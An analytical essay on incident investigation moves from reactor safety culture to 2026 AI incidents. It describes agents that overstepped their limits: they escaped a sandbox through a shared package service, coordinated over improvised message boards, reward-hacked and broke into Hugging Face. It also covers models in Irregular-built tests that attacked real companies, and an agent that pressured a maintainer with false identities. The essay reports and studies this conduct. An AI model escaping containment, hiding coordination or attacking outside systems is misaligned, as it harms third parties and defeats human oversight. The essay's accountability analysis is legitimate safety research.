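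The assessors had good reasons to distrust the survey. Many respondents had given all 79 statements the same or nearly the same score. Over 90% said they had a basic understanding of nuclear safety culture, but only two of more than 50 people interviewed recognised that it concerned behaviour. The interview result partly reflects whether people knew the official definition, and an operator who didn't know it could easily still check every latch with care. The assessors also knew that a fuel element had melted, so hindsight bias could have affected which evidence they found convincing.

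Phillips wrote that the circumstances had built up over time and made an incident of some sort "inevitable". The calculation by Lake and colleagues gives a 10% chance over ten years, which is too high for a reactor but far from inevitable. Even if the real risk was several times greater, another laboratory with the same habits could easily have gone ten years without an accident, and probably nobody would have investigated its culture.

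"Culture" is therefore a reasonable finding at NIST when it refers to shallow investigations and to audits that managers ignored. As a description of the crew on 4 January, it adds little to the fact that they lacked training, and it makes their lack of training sound like a character flaw. The Los Alamos finding is weaker because it relies more on managers' opinions and covers so many unrelated incidents.

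### Does public blame reduce reporting?

Public accusations could plausibly make people hide mistakes, but it is unclear whether Nanos's accusation did so at Los Alamos. In one case that seems to fit, two employees accidentally inhaled fumes while mixing acids in June 2005, and one of them did not report the incident to management for seven weeks, despite having gone to hospital. But employees had allegedly covered up the laser accident before Nanos made his accusation. GAO gives no count of reports after the shutdown to compare with the 98 before it. Even with such a count, the effect of the accusation would be hard to separate from that of closing the laboratory for months, because people who are not doing experiments have fewer accidents to report.

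Comparing Los Alamos with NIST cannot show how much public blame adds to concealment and sparse reporting. NIST did not publicly threaten its operators, and the assessors found people open in interviews. But the reactor's staff seem to have been writing few incident reports since long before the accident. Most of those that Lake and colleagues received dated from 1967 to the mid-1970s, and the latest was from 2006. The outside experts' concerns included a "punishing culture", so staff may not have felt safe admitting mistakes even without a public accusation. The two cases do show that concealment and sparse reporting can occur without public blame from the top.

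A change in Danish law gives better evidence on how punishment affects reporting. In 2001 Denmark introduced confidential reporting for air traffic controllers, with protection from punishment for most of the mistakes they reported. The Global Aviation Information Network, an industry safety group, reported in *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) that controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Controllers are unlikely to have made 65 times as many mistakes, so most of the rise must have come from more frequent reporting. But the law also made reporting compulsory and set fines for failing to report, and there was no comparison group, so the figures do not show how much of the increase came from removing the threat of punishment.

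Amy Edmondson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, studied the same problem in hospitals. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she compared eight units in two hospitals, using a staff survey and counts of medication errors. The rate of detected errors varied roughly tenfold and, contrary to her expectation, was higher in units where staff rated their nurse manager and teamwork highly. A colleague who did not know the error rates then interviewed staff and ranked the units by openness. His ranking closely matched the ranking by detected errors. Edmondson concluded that the better-led units were probably more willing to reveal mistakes, rather than more prone to making them. The sample was small and managers were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the units could explain part of the result.

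## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026

Experiments at AI laboratories can also do harm outside the building, although the dangerous material is software. In July 2026, while OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, some of the models broke into another company's systems. The models were running as agents, which means they had tools, such as a command line, and carried out tasks over many steps without a person approving each one. OpenAI ran them in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep models under test away from outside systems.

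Developers train such models partly by trial and error. A program scores each attempt at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Because the score is an imperfect measure of what the developers want, a model can learn to score well in ways they did not intend, such as looking up the answers to a test instead of working them out. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is one kind of misalignment, which is behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended.

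### A reversed sign in 2019

A score can also be wrong. In 2019 a team at OpenAI was training a language model to continue passages in ways that people liked. People rated samples of its writing, and the training pushed the model towards text that would get high ratings. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues report in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) that a code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the worst text scored best. The mistake also affected a second term, meant to keep the text close to ordinary English, and the output stayed fluent. The raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever passage it started from.

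The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. The raters had presumably been seeing the results but had no way to stop the run. The team suggested giving them something like the cord in a Toyota factory that lets any worker halt the production line.

An investigator could classify this as an active error, because someone made a mistake when changing the code, or as a design fault, because nothing checked the sign and nobody who was awake could stop the training. Blaming the model would be odd, because it had learned what the formula rewarded.

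### The intrusion

In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. The company had been running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack on a practice target. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public products from helping with attacks, so safety depended on the sandbox. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could fetch software packages from a shared internal service.

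From 8 July, agents got past the network controls through that service. They also used it to exchange messages, which was not its purpose. Between 11 and 13 July, they entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and copied credentials, private data and source code.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

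OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the answers to the test, but METR thinks the main aim was to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had found a way to generate answers that would pass. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that a second check would read the record of their work and reject any answer not obtained in the intended way. Hundreds of agents therefore attacked Hugging Face for clues about a check that OpenAI was not running. An analyst using Leveson's method would identify this as a controller acting on a wrong model of its process.

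### What the staff saw and did

Most of OpenAI's report concerns the agents, but it also gives dates for the main decisions by staff.

| Date in 2026 | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | No shutdown recorded |
| 27 June | A security alert led to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the software service to exchange messages and move through the network | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
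| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service | Took the service offline, closed the flaw and brought up a rebuilt copy |
| 7 July | The flaw they had found was closed | Resumed the cyber tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert, then Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face of the link |
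| 23–29 July | One more version of the research model was still running | Reported the model family shut down by 23 July, and shut down the last version on 29 July |

The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July. Less than 47 hours later, just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the outside internet through it, using a different flaw. The response began only after an alert on 19 July about an attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's monitoring had therefore missed the intrusion at Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier.

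### Rival explanations

OpenAI attributes the incident to previously unknown flaws in the software service and to misaligned models. It describes a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, models that kept trying, and messages that drew agents away from their own work. It also accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The word "rare" is hard to reconcile with the rest of OpenAI's report. OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent. Agents had been leaving messages for each other since 12 May, eight weeks before the intrusion. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, so agents met such tasks routinely. These three conditions were also not independent, and they look much more like the results of a common cause than three separate pieces of bad luck. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of those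 discussed on the message board, which means that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join. An agent with an impossible task and a long time to work on it tends to look for other ways to pass, and these agents had a message board full of others in the same position.

The number of impossible tasks is uncertain. METR cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be attacked in the way the task requires, which is well above OpenAI's 22%. The creators may have overestimated, or models may at some point have passed impossible tasks by cheating.

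Agents got out through unknown flaws, which nobody could have fixed before they were found. But the first message board didn't depend on a flaw, because OpenAI had given many agents the same credentials for the shared service. By 6 July, OpenAI also knew that its agents could find new flaws in that service, because they had just done so.

Some early commentary blamed the incident on a runaway machine. In July the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), an American magazine on man-made dangers, published an analysis describing a model "going out of control". By September the Bulletin had published a very different account. Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026), an article on a conservative news site, summarises that account's conclusion as "chiefly a human failure". According to this summary, OpenAI's engineers recognised that a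 model was exploiting a weakness and chose not to intervene so they could see what it could do.

OpenAI's report supports only part of this. Staff did let a run continue on 27 June after seeing agents misuse the service. But the report does not give curiosity as their reason, and it states that they closed the weakness they found in July. If OpenAI's chronology is right, nobody watched the attack on Hugging Face and let it continue. "Human failure" is also too broad a category, like the "human element" in the review of criticality accidents. It covers the person on call, the engineers who gave many agents one set of credentials, and the managers who restarted the tests, and a company would need a different remedy for each.

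Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) present the conclusions of a Princeton University report in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They describe a "64-day sequence of operational failures", from the first sighting on 26 May to the last shutdown on 29 July, and consider these the ordinary failures of a company that did not act on its own alarms. They reject the words "rogue" and "misaligned" because these make a model sound like an independent culprit, and they add that nothing suggests the agents were uncontrollable.

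Their sequence matches OpenAI's dates, but two details make the company look worse than the evidence does. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, so the hazardous experiment ended on day 54. Nguyen and colleagues also mention the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages in their entry for 27 June, but METR's figures are for 8 to 13 July, on a new board that agents set up after OpenAI had wiped the old one. As far as anyone has reported, the on-call staff saw nothing on that scale in June.

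OpenAI could control the agents in the sense that it could always switch them off, and doing so ended the attack on its own systems. It was less able to contain them while they ran, since they got through the repaired boundary within two days. The Princeton argument is strong as a criticism of people who did not switch the agents off, but weaker as a claim that the containment problem was routine.

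Other critics have taken similar positions. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said in a programme posted by the AI Now Institute that the company had sidelined "very basic engineering practices". The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* quotes Kyle Ryan of the security company Pensar, who called the intrusion "more of a defensive failure than exceptionally good offense". Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues instead that attempts to play down the model's misalignment miss the point.

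These accounts conflict less than their authors suggest, since they mostly differ in how far back they trace the causes. OpenAI traces the behaviour back through the model to its training, which it describes frankly. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found the hidden original, copied it and earned a reward, which made such behaviour more likely in future. As in 2019, the model learned what the score rewarded, but this time the score was incomplete rather than reversed. People had designed the tasks and the scoring, so "the model was misaligned" can be a true statement about a design fault without excusing anybody.

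Blaming the agent becomes an excuse if the analysis ends there. The first official account of the Chernobyl accident blamed the operators, and the organisation that had designed the reactor helped write that account. A company that blames its agent is also blaming an operator, but one that the company itself designed.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has published an essay calling the incident a normal accident, which in Perrow's theory requires both complexity and tight coupling. The incident was complex, since agents that were supposed to be isolated affected each other through a service that nobody thought of as a means of communication. It is less clear that it was tightly coupled. Once agents were running their own commands at Hugging Face, they gained administrator access to several groups of machines in under 13 hours, which left little time to react. But the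 staff had six weeks before that, and on at least three occasions they had evidence in front of them and could have stopped to think.

### The decision of 27 June

Nobody suggests that the on-call staff wanted agents to break out, and OpenAI's report mentions no rule that required them to stop the run. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the models may have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI's policy called for a pause in development. They based that judgement on the attack in July, so nobody on call in June could have knowingly broken the policy on those grounds. The verdict on the on-call staff therefore depends on the substitution test, that is, on whether an equally competent responder with the same information would probably have given the same advice.

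There is a fair case that they would. The alert was for scanning activity inside the research network, and the responders traced it to a test in which agents were supposed to attack software. Such a test normally produces activity that looks like an attack. The crew at J-PARC reset its alarms in 2013 for much the same reason. As far as OpenAI reports, the responders had also found no sign that anything had left the company's network during that run.

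The case against them starts with the fact that the test was allowed to run without filters because the sandbox was expected to contain it. The responders had found agents exchanging messages and moving through the network using a service meant for something else. That did not prove the sandbox had failed, but it removed the reason for trusting it. Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*, reports a related criticism from Daniel Alabi of the University of Illinois, who said that OpenAI had relied on an assessment made at the start of the test when it should have reassessed the risk each time the agents acquired a new capability.

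On 26 May, a month earlier, another team had seen both a message board and unauthorised internet access. A responder who knew this would have recognised the June activity as a repeat, and most competent responders would then probably have stopped the run. Without that knowledge, a responder might well have let it continue based on the alert alone. OpenAI does not say whether the responders knew about the May sighting. However, it says the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the message board on 5 and 6 July, although their own on-call staff had identified one on 27 June. This makes it fairly likely that news of the May sighting had not reached the responders either.

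OpenAI could test this with Fischhoff's design by showing responders at other companies the records up to 27 June, mixed with records of alerts that led to no incident. Nobody seems to have tried this. The only available comparison is with Anthropic, a rival laboratory, whose models also reached real systems during tests, after a misunderstanding with a contractor, according to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026). OpenAI was therefore not alone in overestimating its containment, but this is little evidence of how a responder elsewhere would have read the alert.

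Even if the on-call staff pass the test, the advice was a poor choice given the risk. Suppose that stopping a run means losing two days of work and that a break-in at another company means losing sixty. Stopping is then the better choice whenever the chance of a break-in is above about 3%. Few people who saw agents moving through the network could have been confident that the chance was lower. But a person on call has little time for this calculation, and may be reluctant to interrupt a colleague's experiment on a suspicion.

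OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they receive an urgent alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. Under that rule, the same people with the same evidence would probably have stopped the run in June. Changing the rule is a better remedy than replacing the staff, and it suggests that the earlier arrangement was an organisational cause of the incident.

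The decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to defend. The people who made it had two days instead of a few hours, and they knew that agents had taken control of an internal service through a flaw unknown to its makers. They responded as companies normally do after a break-in, by fixing the flaw, changing the credentials and rebuilding the machine. That may be adequate against an outsider who has to find a new way in, but OpenAI was about to start tens of thousands of new agents inside its defences, some with several days to work, and give them access to the same kind of service. Somebody should have asked what would happen if the service had a second flaw.

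### Earlier warnings

Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had predicted incidents like this for years and that people often dismissed the predictions. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in the same magazine that AI developers had long expected one and that the best engineers still did not know how to prevent it, which she called an "open secret" (Toner, 2026). Such general warnings do not support a charge of hubris, because they were not about any particular test, service or weakness.

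*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026), published on 18 May, came closer. It described how agents that run into ordinary faults, such as a missing file or a blocked web page, can turn to unsafe or harmful behaviour as they look for another way to finish the task. This fits what OpenAI later found in its records for the same month. Two of its training tasks had depended on files that the agents could not reach, and the agents had looked for ways round the restriction. But the paper appeared only eight days before the first sighting by staff, and there is no evidence that anyone responsible for the tests had read it.

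The warnings from inside the company were the most specific. The sighting of 26 May involved the same service, the same kind of message board and the same result, access to the internet. It would meet the test for hubris if the team that saw it told someone who could change the sandbox and that person ignored the warning. OpenAI confirms the sighting but not what followed. The findings of 5 July did reach people with the power to act, who responded within hours, so the criticism there is that they misjudged the remedy.

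The full list of security alerts from OpenAI's research network between May and July, including those that proved harmless, would help to settle the matter, as would whatever the company's staff had put in writing. Nguyen and colleagues mention three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed after they raised alarms about its internal processes. If any of them described this hazard before July, the case for hubris would be much stronger.

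On the public evidence, it is fair to call the organisation overconfident, because it let its best attackers operate behind a boundary it had just seen fail. It is too early to say the same of any individual.

### What METR and Redwood were not asked

The investigation by METR and Redwood is the only independent one with access to the agents' records, and it barely covers decisions by staff. OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. Six were about the models: which ones took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid anything and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI asked for, was whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed.

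By agreement, the investigators did not examine:

- how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, or how far the security breach extended;
- whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, or how it had arisen in training;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how well OpenAI had investigated the incident and planned its remedies.

The sighting of 26 May falls outside the dates the investigation covered. The advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July fall inside them, but none of the seven questions was about why people had decided as they did. The questions were about models and a test, so the findings will be too, however honest the investigators are. OpenAI is therefore both the subject of the inquiry into its staff's decisions and almost the only source of evidence for it, though several public authorities have since begun their own inquiries.

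METR discloses other limits. Its team spent six days on the premises, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR states that the report notes any omission important to its conclusions. OpenAI paid no fee but provided the computing for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000. METR also acknowledges that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in influenced some of its drafting choices.

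The team had about 1,300 transcripts, most far too long for a person to read. It gave much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The copies made a number of errors, and METR thought they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR found no case of deliberate deception but was not confident it would have noticed one. The main facts about numbers and timing are probably sound, because the team could check them against the messages, but its impressions of why agents acted as they did deserve more caution.

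### Running the operator again

The substitution test normally relies on asking colleagues, or on a lucky coincidence like the one at Davis-Besse. Investigators could not have Slotin repeat his experiment with proper spacers to see what he would do. When the operator is an AI model, they can give exact copies of it the same task a thousand times, change one condition and count the outcomes.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. It then changed the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, and the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. OpenAI reports that the propensity to attack infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the harness and system prompt it uses for ChatGPT. It also reports a drop to less than 1% of the original level with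 those of Codex, its programming product, in what it calls preliminary experiments.

If the figure is right, the surroundings were a very powerful cause. That does not rule out the model as a cause too, because causes do not divide into shares that add up to 100%. An invented table illustrates this with the number of runs in every 100,000 in which a model attacks something outside its task.

| | Bare test setup | Production setup |
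|---|---|---|
| Persistent research model | 20,000 | 200 |
| More cautious model | 200 | 2 |

In this example, changing either the setup or the model produces a hundredfold reduction, but neither result would show that 99% of the cause had been found. OpenAI has published the equivalent of one row, without the absolute numbers or the name of the model it used. It had stopped running the main research model by 25 July, so the row may describe a different model.

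When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that attempts to probe forbidden infrastructure had become more frequent during one of the runs that produced the research model. Later versions of the model therefore made such attempts more often than earlier ones, presumably in a similar environment, which suggests that training was a cause alongside the setup. Like the hundredfold figure, this is OpenAI's own measurement, but it is less flattering to the company, which gives it somewhat more weight.

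OpenAI has a commercial reason to show that its products are safer than its experiments. "Can drop" may also describe the best of several results. The instructions and the software changed together, so the published figures do not show which made the difference. If a few sentences of instruction accounted for most of the difference, OpenAI could easily have added them to its tests, and leaving them out would look like a serious omission. An instruction to leave other companies' systems alone need not make a model worse at attacking a practice target, though OpenAI might object that it would lower the scores the tests were meant to measure.

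A hundredfold reduction would also leave some risk at this scale. Suppose OpenAI started 20,000 agents, which fits METR's "tens of thousands", and 700 joined the attack. If each agent's chance of joining fell 100-fold, about seven would still join. The number could be lower, since most agents joined after others had shown how. Seven agents might not have got far, although a single agent could also be enough to carry out an attack.

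The substitution test is hard to apply to copies of one model. Of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the message board in the period leading up to the attack, over 90% took part. If 90% of a group of engineers had done the same thing, an investigator would conclude that the situation was to blame. But nearly all these agents were copies of one model, so their agreement shows mainly that the model behaves consistently. A flaw in its training would appear in every copy, which makes it a common-cause failure. To apply the test fairly, an investigator would have to put models from other developers in the same sandbox, with the same impossible tasks and the same messages already posted.

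Outsiders cannot yet conduct a proper search for root causes with the research model, which mattered most. According to The Decoder, METR thinks such a search requires investigators to be able to run all the models involved, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. Ideally they would also retrain a model without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR's team could interview researchers and run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, which was a sensible precaution, and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either.

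## Misconfigured tests of AI models in 2026

OpenAI's agents had to get through a network barrier before they could attack Hugging Face. In another group of tests in 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the internet through connections that should have been closed. Irregular, a security company in Tel Aviv, had built all the tests in this second group.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic and OpenAI had removed or reduced the models' usual filters, as OpenAI had done for ExploitGym.

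### Real organisations in the exercise

Anthropic started searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic published the results a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Staff had reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found three incidents across six of them.

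In four of the six runs, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems and gained access to a database with several hundred rows. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious code in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems ran the code before the library removed it about an hour later, and the model then entered a security company's database. In the last run, an unreleased research model lost contact with its target, looked for others and broke into an unrelated company's application.

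This search had missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

The other three companies have published much less. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had broken into a real website whose name matched a fictional target's. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said it was investigating, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Google confirmed its case only after the Wall Street Journal reported it. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it had no need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended.

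| Laboratory | When the breaches happened | Outside organisations | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January, and from April | Three, plus those in the January case | Its own reports in July and September |
| OpenAI | Not given | One website | Its own statement on 4 August |
| Meta | Not given | One | Confirmed to reporters in early August |
| Google | May | Three | Confirmed on 18 September after a press report |

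Adding up the third column would not give a reliable total, because the same victim may appear in more than one row. Irregular's August account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, says that models from several customers had attacked the same real domain. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026) reports that security researchers criticised Irregular for not giving a total.

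### Human error and time pressure

At a conference in London on 3 November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, attributed the incidents to a human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg. He said that, because of a misunderstanding, Irregular had not set up the tests' "isolation guards" as planned. He called the fix "actually very straightforward" and said that Irregular had solved the problem the same day.

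The repair may well have taken a day, but the fault lasted much longer. Anthropic's first known breach was in January, Google's breaches were in May, and Anthropic did not notify Irregular until 27 July. Either one open connection or several similar ones therefore went unnoticed for about six months. Time pressure can explain why somebody chose the wrong setting, but it is a weak explanation for why nobody found it in all that time.

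The number of faults is also unclear. Irregular traced the problem to a "single evaluation scenario", but each of Anthropic's first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. In one, the model's own machine had direct internet access, and in another, the model reached the internet through the machines it was supposed to attack. If a single setting controlled all these connections, the fault was in something the scenarios shared. Otherwise, Irregular's engineers made more than one error, and Lahav's account is too simple.

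Irregular also blamed "human oversight" for choosing a fictional name that belonged to a real domain. Its staff normally check for this, but the domain was little known and they missed it. A better check would have helped in only some of the cases, since a name did not mislead Mythos 5 or the research model. The name would not have mattered if the connection had been closed.

### Who could have checked the isolation

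An investigator who stops after finding the wrong setting will report human error. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) attributes the Google case to human error. That is probably correct but incomplete, because it leaves open who could have found the mistake before a model did.

Irregular was in the best position to catch the problem, because it had built the environments. But its customers could also have asked for proof that the tests were isolated, or checked this themselves. Anthropic acknowledged that carefully validating every internet connection before the tests, or monitoring the tests live, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It added that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly.

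Reading transcripts would have been the least efficient of these checks. Reviewers choosing at random would have had to read more than 15,000 of the 141,006 transcripts to have an even chance of finding at least one of the six runs. Irregular said the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. An engineer could have found the open connection without finding a breach, by trying to reach a public website from every machine in the test, including the targets, before starting.

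Anthropic called the cause a misunderstanding between itself and its partner, Irregular. Irregular sometimes gives models controlled internet access because real attackers have it, so someone had to decide whether each test would include it and tell the other company. Irregular has since promised a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and assumptions, which suggests that the two companies had no reliable record to compare. Another competent engineer without such a record could easily have made the same mistake, so whoever chose the setting would probably pass the substitution test, although nobody outside the companies knows what that person had been told.

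Irregular's typical turnaround was 48 to 72 hours, for work that generally involved thousands of simulations. The seven runs that Anthropic identified each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a long run could take up half the schedule before anyone reviewed it. Irregular does not say who set these deadlines. Its customers wanted results before releasing their models, so they probably had considerable influence over the schedule. If so, the time pressure was an organisational cause that the laboratories shared with their contractor.

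In its statement, Meta cited no cause beyond Irregular's misconfiguration. Anthropic went further and wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", though this was a policy for choosing remedies, not an admission that it was entirely at fault.

### Why one setting was enough

The tests seemed to have several layers of protection. The network was supposed to be closed, the models had been through safety training, and the laboratories could read the records afterwards. But most of these layers depended on the same assumption, that the tests were properly contained. Anthropic wrote that testing models without the usual filters is safe only if that is true. Nobody was watching the runs closely enough to stop one, presumably because a simulated attack on a simulated company seemed harmless.

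The models had also been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, so when one of them reached a real company's systems, it had a reason to treat those systems as part of the exercise. The wrong setting both removed the barrier and made the instructions false. Like the valve light at Three Mile Island, the instructions reflected what people had intended, and nobody had checked them against the actual network.

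This was a common-cause failure within each test. There was another across the industry, because four competing laboratories used the same contractor.

The four laboratories had good reasons to use an outside tester. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argued that independent assessments help to validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. Anthropic wanted more varied scenarios than it could build alone. The reasons all four chose Irregular are less well documented. A tester needs access to unreleased models, which laboratories do not give out freely, so a company that has already earned their trust has an advantage over a newcomer. Irregular had about 50 employees by September, according to *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm*, an article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes. Omer Nevo, Irregular's technology chief,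 said that the company had lost no clients over the incidents.

In a hypothetical example, a tester has a 5% chance each year of leaving a connection open for all its customers. If four laboratories use four independent testers, the chance that at least one laboratory is affected is about 19%, but the chance that all four are is only 1 in 160,000. If they share one tester, both chances are 5%. Sharing a tester therefore means that one mistake affects all four laboratories at once, which matters if governments or the public are relying on four separate sets of tests. It does not make any one laboratory less safe, and the average number affected is 0.2 a year in either case.

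Sharing a supplier also has an advantage, because a fault that one customer finds can be fixed for all of them. Irregular told OpenAI about its incident on 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic. If anyone had noticed the January breach when it happened, the ones in April and May might not have occurred. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside testers must meet before they run unreleased models without filters.

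The investigation took longer than the warning. Globes reported in August that Irregular had lacked suitable monitoring tools and that people spent days reconstructing the events, with each laboratory investigating its own part. Lawyers had to consider whether Irregular could legally share its logs and transcripts with the laboratories. Anyone comparing how different models behaved in the same faulty test would have faced the same obstacle.

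### When the target looked real

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It reversed much of that judgement in September. Its researchers had relied on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, and they now thought their claims about what the models believed had been too strong. They also found that the models themselves reasoned in a biased way, reading the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and pursued the task recklessly.

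The simplest case is Opus 4.7, which recognised at some point in all four of its runs that the company was real but never stopped for that reason. It assumed that the company was a permitted target and rarely questioned this.

Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. To test this, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of evidence from the run. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in about 1% of its steps. The researchers also restarted the run from chosen points and changed the evidence. At one of these points, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of copies that acknowledged it might be real from about 11% to 88%. But about 45% still took actions outside the exercise, about the same share as before. Only an unambiguous notice that the system was on the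 public internet made every copy abandon the original plan, and 22% then looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

The research model stopped when it recognised a real company's name. Anthropic first presented this as encouraging, but when it restarted the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If each set of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, the model would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time, but it might have continued indefinitely if the chances were closely linked.

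The same caution applies to Google's claim that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. A model that stops only half the time would have a one-in-eight chance of stopping in all three. Gemini had also entered the companies' systems before it stopped, so stopping at best limited the damage.

Anthropic's experiments also produced evidence against blaming the model alone. The research model lost its target because the machine was set to shut down after 24 hours, and the model had no approved way to give up, though the test's designers could have included one. When the researchers restarted the run from that point and offered the model a command for ending an impossible task, it used the command every time.

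In July, Anthropic thought that clear instructions about permitted targets would probably have prevented the incidents. Later experiments make this less certain. A reminder of the limits stopped Mythos 5 90% of the time when placed immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when placed three steps earlier in a run of almost 1,900 steps. Instructions at the start might still have kept the model from choosing the plan, but this experiment did not test that.

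Anthropic came closer to a proper substitution test by putting different models in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. Because every model faced the same situation, the difference must come from the models. But any model that called this environment a simulation was right, so the percentages may not apply to the real internet.

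These are Anthropic's findings about its own products, and other AI models did much of the grading. The findings are mostly unfavourable to the company, which makes them more believable, but it also used them to argue for slowing the development of advanced AI. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks.

### Internet access by design

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation that compared two simulated networks, one established and one new, by running seven models on them in a total of 122 runs. In this case, the institute had deliberately switched on internet access so that the models could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters.

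In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but thought several cases had come close to causing it.

Of the 10 runs, nine involved Mythos 5 (about 21% of its 43 runs) and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3% of its 35). The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs. This again suggests that the choice of model mattered, but the percentages are rough. Later agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent. Some of the other models may also have been unable to do anything similar.

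The test has other limits as a measure of conduct. It was not designed to compare behaviour with and without internet access. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI thinks this probably encouraged unsanctioned behaviour, but some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. AISI is also unsure when the agents recognised that they were dealing with real people.

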